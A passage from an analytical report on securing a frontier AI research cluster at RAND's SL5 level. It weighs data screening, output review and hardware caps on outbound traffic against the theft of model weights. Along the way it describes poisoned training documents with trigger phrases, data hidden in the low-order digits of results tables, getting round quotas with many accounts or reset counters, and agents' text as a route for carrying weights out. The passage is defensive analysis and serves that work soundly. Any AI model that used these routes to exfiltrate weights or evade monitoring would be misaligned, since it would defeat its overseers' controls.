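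This link is attractive to a saboteur, because a false shutdown order stops work worth $200,000 an hour. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to approve critical operations on protected models, and the operator could apply the same rule to shutdown orders. But the US government catalogue they build on warns that a two-person rule can be dangerous when safety requires an immediate response. A reasonable compromise is to let any one of several authorised people pause the cluster but require two to restart it. A false half-hour pause would cost about $100,000, much less than the loss from a real attack that continues while staff look for a second approver.

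An attacker inside might also block the order. To guard against this, the operator can set the cluster to pause unless it receives a signed message every ten minutes, but a broken cable would then stop training too. A power switch outside the protected zone avoids the problem, since the cluster cannot override it and no data needs to cross the boundary. Cutting the power loses the work since the last checkpoint and may damage some equipment, so it suits emergencies better than routine pauses.

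Security and research can conflict when a fault needs urgent repair. RAND's SL5 benchmark puts security well ahead of availability, and gives the example of refusing to connect an outside device to the isolated network even to debug a critical production fault. Some faults will take longer to fix under this rule.

### Screening incoming data

The SL5 Standard's summary requires all external data to stay in the staging area until it has passed automated detection and human review. Under the detailed rules, however, automated detectors screen everything, but people review only what the detectors have quarantined. The operator can review all the quarantined data or a sample large enough to show whether the detectors work.

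A rule that people must read everything would be impossible to follow. At three words for every four tokens, the example corpus of 30 trillion tokens has 22.5 trillion words. One person who reads 250 words a minute would need:

22.5 trillion words ÷ 250 words per minute ÷ 60 minutes = 1.5 billion hours

With 2,000 working hours in a year, that is 750,000 years. A team of 1,000 readers would need 750 years.

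Even the quarantined part may be too large for people to review. If the average document is 5 KB, the corpus has 24 billion documents, and each takes almost four minutes to read. The number of reviewers the operator needs then depends on the number of false alarms.

| Share of documents the detectors flag | Documents to review | Working time for one reader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.4 million | 75 years |
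| 1 in 100,000 | 240,000 | 7.5 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 24,000 | 9 months |

If the detectors flag one document in a million, a team of ten could review every flagged document in about a month. If they flag one in 10,000, the operator would have to review a sample, discard the flagged documents unread, or make the detectors less sensitive. Discarding them does little harm to a corpus of web text, which loses only 0.01 per cent of its documents. If the flagged item is a rare dataset or a software package that researchers have requested by name, a person has to review it.

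Random samples are useful for finding common faults but not for finding a careful attacker. Suppose reviewers read 100,000 random documents, which takes about three person-years. They would almost certainly notice a filter that lets through advertisements in one document in 100. But if an attacker has placed 500 harmful documents in the corpus, the chance that the sample includes even one is about 0.2 per cent.

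Most inspection therefore has to be automated, and it can take longer than the transfer. Suppose a small language model reads every document, running on 1,000 accelerators in the staging area that each process 50,000 tokens a second. Screening the corpus would take about a week, compared with 27 hours to send it over a 10 Gb/s link. Screening the daily 100 GB of user conversations would take about eight minutes. More accelerators would shorten both times, but they would have to sit outside the SL5 Network and so could not work on protected models.

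Thiergart and colleagues consider reliable detection of adversarial content an unsolved research problem, so this week may not provide much protection. A poisoned document, written to make a model misbehave when a certain phrase later appears in its input, may look like any other web page. Under the standard, operators should record which version of a detector screened each piece of data, so that they can rescan it when detectors improve. Rescanning data that is already inside needs no new transfer, but it cannot remove what a model has learned from the data in the meantime.

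Since the benefit is uncertain, the operator should use the available delay where it does the least harm. A corpus that researchers ordered months ahead can wait several weeks for a second or third detector. Code that runs with wide privileges should face the strictest thresholds, as the standard recommends, even though researchers want it sooner. A correction to a bad data file in the middle of a run is the hardest case. It is urgent, and an attacker who knows that urgent files get less scrutiny could cause the fault to send the correction. The safest source for the correction is text that passed screening earlier and is already stored inside the boundary.

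### Checking what leaves

Organisations that hold health records or government statistics face a similar problem with outgoing results. Many let researchers analyse the records only in a secure research environment, such as one built with the Alan Turing Institute's Data Safe Haven. Staff check each table or chart before it leaves to make sure it does not identify anyone.

The example cluster could copy this for a few releases but not for its daily traffic. If each of the 1,000 researchers asked for two releases a day and each check took ten minutes, the work would fill 333 hours a day, or the full time of 42 checkers. The wait would be longer than ten minutes because requests arrive unevenly. For a single checker with requests arriving at random and checks of varying length, a standard result from queueing theory gives:

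average time to release = average checking time ÷ (1 − share of the day the checker is busy)

A checker who is busy 80 per cent of the time releases a result after 50 minutes on average. At 95 per cent, the average is 3 hours and 20 minutes. A shared pool of checkers would be faster, but its members would know less about each team's work. To keep waits short, the operator has to pay for checkers who are often idle.

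People also cannot read the volumes involved. RAND's SL5 benchmark requires several people to approve anything that leaves the completely isolated network, and limits these transfers to 50 GB a month. If they were all text, reading each month's 50 GB once would occupy about 3,900 full-time reviewers. RAND expects such transfers to be rare, and they could be mostly data files that nobody reads line by line. People could not feasibly review the agents' 30 million or more actions a day.

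The comparison with health data is also weak because a checker of medical statistics looks for something visible, such as a table cell that describes only two patients, while stolen weights can be invisible. A results table with 10,000 numbers to seven significant figures could hide 12.5 KB in the last three digits of its numbers, and a checker would see only ordinary measurements. Rounding the numbers to four figures removes the hidden data without anyone having to find it. Even without rounding, a thief would need 80 million such tables to send out 1 TB, so a limit on volume protects the weights better than a checker does.

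Human checks are more useful for algorithmic secrets, which an outbound cap barely protects. An experienced researcher can recognise a description of an unpublished training method in a draft paper. In the two-boundary design, these checks belong at the outer boundary, where finished papers, published code and reports leave the SL5 Network. There may be only a few dozen releases a week, and most can wait several days while two people read every page.

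At the enclave boundary, automatic checks of format and volume can handle metrics, alerts and agents' code within seconds. To make these checks strict, software should follow RAND's SL4 benchmark by recognising every communication as one of a small set of well-understood types and raising an alert about anything else. People can then read a sample after the messages have left, as RAND recommends at SL3 for traffic to and from the weights. This review comes too late to stop those messages, but it can expose a theft that would take months to complete.

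The single-boundary design makes this harder, because metrics, agents' reports and draft papers all leave through the same line. The operator has to sort them by type and hold only the free text that people will read, since delaying every message by several days would stop the research. A researcher in a hurry has an incentive to paste a paragraph into a field meant for a fault code, so the automatic check has to reject any field that accepts free text.

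## Whether the necessary outbound traffic fits under a cap

Inspection can miss a theft, but an outbound cap limits the loss whether or not anyone notices. The argument for it goes as follows:

1. The weights of a frontier model are very large.
2. The outputs that research needs are much smaller.
3. Hardware can enforce a limit that lets the outputs through but not the weights.
4. Theft over the network would therefore take too long to be useful.

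Rinberg and colleagues state that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 GB, whatever the method of attack. They cite RAND's 2024 study, a 2025 Anthropic publication and Ryan Greenblatt for the idea. In 2024, Greenblatt proposed limiting total uploads from servers that handle public requests so tightly that even an attacker who controlled all of them could not get the model weights out.

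Greenblatt gave compression and upload limits about a 25 per cent chance of cheaply forcing attackers to break into the building, and about a 60 per cent chance of being a useful line of defence without a strong guarantee. His main uncertainty was how much text a company's best model writes compared with the number of its weights. The SL5 Standard depends on the same comparison.

### Three ways of working

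The table adds up the example cluster's main outbound flows for three ways of working. It assumes the arrangement whose traffic is hardest to fit under a cap, in which the boundary is drawn tightly around the weights and both the researchers and the agents' experiments are outside it.

| What leaves in a day | Everything customary | Reduced | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' sessions | Remote screens, 9 TB | Text terminals, 14 GB | None |
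| Metrics and telemetry | Raw telemetry, 14 TB | Per-layer metrics, 14 GB | 500 metrics, 69 MB |
| Evaluation results | All transcripts, 46 GB | All transcripts, 46 GB | Scores only, 10 MB |
| Agents' text | Plain text, 518 GB | Compressed tenfold, 52 GB | None |
| **Total** | **23 TB** | **126 GB** | **79 MB** |
| Time to send out 1 TB at that rate | 1 hour | 8 days | 35 years |
| Time to send out 100 GB at that rate | 6 minutes | 19 hours | 3.5 years |

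No useful cap is possible if all the traffic that customarily leaves the cluster must still leave. Errors in the estimates hardly change this, because even if every flow were a tenth of its estimated size, a cap that accommodated them all could let the weights out in ten hours.

The reduced design cuts the traffic by a factor of about 185. Researchers lose their graphical screens and the raw telemetry, but they still get every transcript and everything the agents write. Even so, a thief would need only eight days. In the single-boundary design, where the agents' text stays inside, the reduced total is 74 GB and the theft would take about two weeks.

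Under the minimum design, a thief would need decades to steal the weights, but few laboratories would accept it because nobody outside could read any answers, log excerpts or agents' reports. The agents' experiments would also have to run on the same side of the boundary as the weights, which would expose the weights to the risks of unsigned code.

Most researchers would probably want something between the last two columns. The example cluster's monitoring records (metrics, telemetry summaries, log excerpts and crash reports) come to 4.0 GB a day. Scores, 10,000 sample answers and one transcript in 100 add about 0.5 GB. With these, people outside could follow the runs, diagnose many of the failures and study how the models behave. At 4.5 GB a day, stealing 1 TB would take about seven months. Trimming the monitoring records to 1.3 GB a day would reduce the total to 1.8 GB and lengthen the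 theft to 18 months.

These figures exclude agents' text. If the agents write little, keep their reasoning inside the cluster and compress the rest tightly, their text adds about 1.2 GB to the 1.8 GB, and the theft takes 11 months.

The disagreement among RAND's experts about output limits may reflect differences between laboratories. A cap of a few gigabytes a day might hardly affect a laboratory that keeps its telemetry inside and runs its agents' experiments next to the model, but a laboratory whose agents send all their code across the boundary would have to stop most of that work.

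### How large the weights really are to a thief

All the times for 1 TB assume that the thief needs the whole file. RAND instead advises operators to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are in memory, and preferably smaller still. One reason is that copies with 4 bits per weight work reasonably well. Another is that many models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parts for any given token, and a thief might get dangerous capabilities from perhaps 25 per cent of the weights. Attackers may also find other ways to reduce the amount of data they need.

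The example cluster's 1 TB is already a 4-bit copy, so cutting it to 100 GB is a strict reading of the advice. If the laboratory keeps its working copy at 16 bits, or 4 TB, a tenfold reduction gives 400 GB. The 100 GB figure still seems a sensible basis for a cap, because a hardware limit may stay in place for years while methods of shrinking models improve.

The discount leaves the minimum design at 3.5 years, which is still a serious obstacle, but it weakens the compromises much more. At 4.5 GB a day, 100 GB gets out in 22 days, and at 1.8 GB a day, in 55 days. An operator who accepts the discount therefore cannot rely on the cap alone for years of protection unless people outside make do with much less data than they would like.

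### Output limits in the published benchmarks

RAND's output limits vary by security level and kind of traffic. At SL3, authorised users may run any code next to the weights if the environment limits its total output, for example to less than 1 per cent of the weights a year. RAND's example is a server that returns at most 400 KB an hour. RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher 1 GB of output a month, with a hard limit of, for example, 50 accounts.

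At SL4, hardware must cap total outbound traffic across all continuous connections at a set share of the weights' size per year, such as 5 per cent. RAND says more research is needed to set this figure more accurately. At SL5, the cap of 50 GB a month covers everything that leaves the isolated network, including disks and paper.

| Limit | Allowed on the example cluster | Time to send out 1 TB | Time to send out 100 GB |
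|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour (SL3) | 9.6 MB a day | 285 years | 29 years |
| 1 per cent of 1 TB a year (SL3) | 27 MB a day | 100 years | 10 years |
| 5 per cent of 1 TB a year (SL4) | 137 MB a day | 20 years | 2 years |
| 50 accounts with 1 GB a month each (SL3) | 1.6 GB a day | 20 months | 2 months |
| 50 GB a month in total (SL5) | 1.6 GB a day | 20 months | 2 months |

The SL3 figures do not fit together. RAND describes the hourly limit as about 100 bits per second, but the arithmetic gives a different answer:

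400,000 bytes ÷ 3,600 seconds = 111 bytes per second, or 889 bits per second

This looks like a confusion of bits with bytes. A link built for 100 bits per second would carry only 45 KB an hour, about a ninth of the amount intended in the example.

The monthly quota is also much looser than the hourly limit. A server that returns 400 KB an hour sends out about 290 MB a month, which is less than one researcher's 1 GB quota. One full quota comes to 12 GB a year, more than 1 per cent of the size of the example weights. Fifty come to 600 GB, or 60 per cent.

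#### What the account limit has to prevent

The quotas work well against one dishonest researcher, who would need eight years to take out 100 GB and 83 years to take out 1 TB. They work less well against an attacker who controls many accounts. An attacker with ten accounts could take out 100 GB in ten months, and one with fifty could do it in two.

The number of accounts therefore matters as much as the size of the quota. Elsewhere in the same benchmark, RAND allows up to 100 people this kind of access, which would double the possible outflow to 1.2 TB a year. If all 1,000 researchers in the example cluster had a quota, they could send out 1 TB a month. With only 50 accounts, the other 950 researchers would have to ask a colleague or use a more restricted program. The quotas would not limit an attacker who could create accounts or reset the counters.

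Monitoring has to detect theft that stays within the quotas. RAND requires software to look for unusual behaviour across all of a user's sessions and across all users at once, so that it can detect theft split into many small transfers. This should work if researchers normally use 50 MB of their 1 GB monthly quota and several accounts suddenly use all of it. But if most researchers use the full quota every month, stolen data could replace ordinary results without changing the total volume.

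Limits on individual accounts are even weaker when the users are agents. RAND suggests limiting how fast a model can generate text for any one set of credentials, and mentions 100 tokens per second. If each of the example cluster's 30,000 agents wrote at 50 tokens per second, well within that limit, together they could send out half the weights in a day.

Software quotas should offer little protection against the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. From SL4 up, RAND does not trust software at the most critical points, because such attackers may take over the machine that counts the traffic.

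#### Whether even the minimum design complies

The minimum design sends out 79 MB a day, or 29 GB a year. That is 2.9 per cent of the size of the weights, which is within the 5 per cent limit at SL4. But RAND wants operators to calculate the limit from the discounted size of the weights, which is 100 GB here. The limit is then 5 GB a year, or about 14 MB a day, and the minimum design sends out almost six times that much.

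The traffic could still fit if the cluster reported the 500 metrics once a minute at four bytes each. The metrics would then take 2.9 MB a day, and 10 MB of scores would bring the total to about 13 MB. Researchers would see the model's error once a minute, which is enough to supervise a run that lasts months, but they would have almost no room left for a log excerpt after a failure.

The SL5 cap is more generous because RAND sets it at a fixed 50 GB a month instead of scaling it to the model. That is 5 per cent of the example weights each month, while the SL4 cap allows 5 per cent a year. The SL4 controls also apply at SL5, so the network links could carry only 50 GB of the yearly total and the rest would have to leave on physical media. RAND wants each device to hold at most a hundredth of the weights, which is 10 GB for the example cluster. That limit would allow an ordinary DVD but rule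 out a hard disk.

### Short bursts of traffic

The times for the three designs are also based on a cap equal to the average traffic, but the operator has to size the link for its busiest minutes.

If the cluster runs its daily evaluations overnight and researchers want all 46 GB of transcripts within an hour of arriving at work, the link must carry 13 megabytes per second. Running continuously at that speed, the link could send out 1 TB in 22 hours, compared with eight days at the reduced design's average rate.

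The effect on the minimum design is even worse. If engineers need one 10 MB log excerpt within ten minutes of a failure, the link must carry about 17 kilobytes per second. A thief could then send out 1.4 GB a day, which would cut the 35 years to less than two, or to ten weeks with the tenfold discount.

The operator can avoid most of this loss by limiting the daily total as well as the speed. A hardware counter could let a 10 MB excerpt through at full speed and close the link once the day's allowance is used up. With an allowance of 89 MB a day, enough for the minimum design and one excerpt, sending out 1 TB would still take about 31 years.

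However, the counter is more complicated than a slow cable. Someone has to be able to reset or replace it when it fails, and an attacker who could reset it every hour would get 24 times the allowance. A faulty program could also use up the day's allowance by mid-morning and leave engineers unable to see an alert that afternoon, so alerts should have a separate, very slow link.

A steady cap can slow a thief more than these calculations suggest, because the thief has to share the link with legitimate traffic. If the metrics stop arriving, researchers will soon ask why. A thief who uses only a tenth of the allowance to avoid notice needs ten times as long. The operator should not rely on this delay, because an attacker who controls the machines on both sides of the link might find ways to make room without anyone missing a result.

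### Smaller models and busier agents

The oldest premise in the argument is that the models are large, which may not remain true. RAND warned in 2024 that limits on output might become untenable if much smaller models gained dangerous capabilities. Greenblatt later became less optimistic about his own proposal for a similar reason. He pointed to a trend towards smaller models, particularly at OpenAI, and to models that reason at length before answering, which makes small models more attractive because their tokens cost less to generate. He guessed, with very low confidence, that one such model had about 100 billion weights.

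At 4 bits each, 100 billion weights take up 50 GB. They could leave the cluster in under ten hours under the reduced design, in 11 days under the 4.5 GB compromise, and in only 21 months even under the minimum design.

As Greenblatt acknowledged, reasoning models also help the defender in one respect. Their reasoning can stay inside the cluster, so less output may need to leave for the same amount of computation. The operator of a research cluster can also choose which models to put under the cap. If the laboratory's strongest internal model is much larger than the ones it sells, the argument for a cap may still hold for that model after it has failed for the others.

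An attacker inside the cluster could try to train a small copy of a large model and steal the copy. This would occupy many accelerators for some time, and an enclave that runs only signed programs should not start such a job. This attack is probably less worrying than compression, which needs no training run on that scale.

The agents' output may be the harder premise to maintain. For agents' text alone, the time a theft takes depends on four quantities:

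days to send out the weights = (number of weights × bits per weight) ÷ (tokens a day × bits per token)

At the volume of text the example cluster's agents send out, stealing the weights would take 1.9 days if the text is uncompressed and 19 days if it is compressed tenfold. To stretch the theft to a year, the operator would have to cut the agents' text to about 2.7 GB a day, roughly 1/190 of the original volume. With the discounted weights, the operator would have to cut it to about 0.27 GB a day.

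The number of agents can grow faster than the number of weights. If the laboratory runs ten times as many agents next year on a model twice as large, and raises the cap in proportion to the agents' traffic, the time needed to copy the weights out falls by a factor of five. Better compression of that traffic could make up for this once, but the operator would have to find a similar saving every year. Researchers would also be able to show exactly how much work they had lost to the cap, but the operator would not be able to see the thefts it had prevented.

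This may be the strongest reason to fix the cap in hardware before the agents need more. A limit that someone must visit a guarded room to change is harder to raise in small steps than a software setting. But if the operator sets the cap too low, the laboratory may move agents' code inside the enclave, where it would be more dangerous than the extra traffic.

### Whether hardware can enforce the limit

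Limiting a single link is easy. RAND suggests cables with limited bandwidth, which no software can speed up. It is harder to ensure that the limited links are the only way out. Data could still leave through a second cable that a contractor installed for maintenance, or on a disk that goes back to the supplier.

Inbound links have to be one-way, because the acknowledgements on a two-way link would use up a strict outbound cap.

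The operator can test the result. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for software inside the protected zone that keeps trying to copy itself and contact an outside computer. It also calls for a team to start from the server that holds the weights and search for overlooked ways to get information out. These tests would find a forgotten connection, but they would be less likely to find a limiting device that someone had altered before delivery to respond to a secret signal.

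If a cluster is divided into enclaves, it would be safer to set the cap for their total outbound traffic. Suppose the operator of the example cluster divides it into ten enclaves, each with a full copy of the weights and a tenth of the outbound allowance. An attacker who controls one enclave would need ten times as long to copy out the weights, but one who controls all ten could take a different tenth from each and finish as quickly as before. The operator would probably run the same software in every enclave, so an attacker who found a flaw in one could use it in the others.

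### When the outputs are too large

In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues require alternative controls where the necessary outputs are too large for the cap, but they do not specify which. They do ask for monitoring of traffic patterns, searches for hidden data and a running count of bytes alongside the cap, all of which depend on noticing a theft.

RAND proposes a different barrier for SL5, in which the weights exist only inside tamper-proof modules that can run and fine-tune the model but have no function for sending the weights out. In 2024 RAND knew of no such device for AI models. It also expected training and research that needs direct access to the weights to take place on an isolated network instead, which would leave much of a research cluster's work outside the modules.

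Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a company could set a different limit for each model, with the strictest for the most capable. That model would only answer short questions from a weaker gateway model, which would write the full text. This would remove nearly all of the most capable model's traffic. But their question-and-answer method still fails on many problems, so for now the company would lose much of the benefit of the more capable model.

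The two-boundary design reduces the traffic that must cross the outer boundary without relying on new technology, because metrics, transcripts and agents' code leave the enclave but stay inside the SL5 Network. The main regular outflow across the outer boundary is finished research. If 50 releases of 10 MB each leave every week, they total 500 MB, and sending out 1 TB at that rate would take 38 years. Sending out the discounted weights would take almost four years.

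The operator could therefore allow the agents a loose cap at the enclave and still have a very tight limit further out. That outer limit would be physical, because the SL5 Network has no outside connection to cap. A thief would need a person or a device to carry the data out, so the defence would depend on guards, searches and control of disks. The network may also include offices in several cities, which would give the guards many more doors to watch. If the laboratory sells the model, the weights also have to leave at some point by an approved route, which needs its own protection.

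### How long a theft must take

A theft that takes 35 years is clearly useless to the attacker, but an operator choosing a cap needs to know whether seven months is long enough. One answer, if the concern is commercial, is that stealing the model should take longer than the model stays valuable. If rivals will have something better in a year, a copy that takes 18 months to steal is worth little commercially. But a model that could help someone attack computer networks or make weapons remains dangerous after better models exist. An SL5 attacker is also prepared to work for years, and so is unlikely to give up after a few months.

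Another answer is that a slow theft gives the defender more time to notice it. If the chance of detection is the same every day, the chance that the thief finishes unnoticed is:

(1 − daily chance of detection) ^ number of days

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) uses a model with a fixed daily chance of detection and finds that compressed weights are easier to steal. The next table applies the formula to the example cluster with an assumed daily chance of 1 per cent.

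| Outbound traffic a day | Chance of taking 1 TB unnoticed | Chance of taking 100 GB unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 126 GB | 92 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 4.5 GB | 11 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 1.8 GB | 0.4 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 79 MB | Practically none | Practically none |

On this view, a cap of a few gigabytes a day is valuable if the thief needs the full terabyte, but much less so if 100 GB is enough. The weak point is the assumption that each day brings a new chance of detection. If the thief uses a method that the monitoring cannot detect, the theft is no more likely to be caught on day 200 than on day one.

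Anthropic is the only frontier laboratory whose outbound limits appear in the material discussed here, and it describes them in terms of detection. *Activating ASL3 Protections*, from May 2025, includes the limits in ASL-3, a set of safeguards for the company's more capable models. When unusual bandwidth use reveals a possible theft, security systems can block the suspicious traffic. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal model weights before being detected.

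This is a more modest aim than a cap that works undetected. Anthropic's report on the same safeguards describes its security measures, which include the outbound limits, two-party authorisation and control of software on staff devices, as protection against non-state attackers. The report shows that a working laboratory can introduce such limits, but not that its research would fit under a cap strict enough for SL5.

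Anthropic also found that the limits forced it to understand how data was leaving its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Other operators could get this benefit before they isolate anything. They could start with a generous cap that triggers an alarm, use the alarms to identify large flows, and lower the cap as they move each flow inside.

### Secrets that fit under any cap

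No cap in these calculations is low enough to protect the methods behind a model. At the minimum design's average of about 900 bytes per second, 20 KB of code describing a new training method would take 22 seconds to leave. At 400 KB an hour, it would take three minutes. An entire 10 MB codebase would take about three hours at the first rate and just over a day at the second.

In the two-boundary design, a thief may not have to get past the Weight Enclave's cap to steal the laboratory's methods. Many of them are already outside the enclave, in the SL5 Network, where researchers write their code and discuss their results. Only the outer boundary protects these methods, and to do that it has to stop people from leaking what they remember.

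*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods are spread across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's knowledge, rather than held in a single file that a company can lock away. The RAND study identifies 44 ways to steal them and recommends dividing the knowledge so that few people or systems hold a complete method.

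This protection undermines some of the measures that make a tight cap bearable. Researchers who receive only summaries need colleagues who know the full records and can tell them what to look for. If the laboratory also restricts who may know about each project, an engineer with an unexplained failure may not be allowed to ask the person who has seen it before. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the highest levels of protection to require isolated facilities and limits on remote work, travel and communication, so security would hinder research well beyond the effects of a cap on outbound data.
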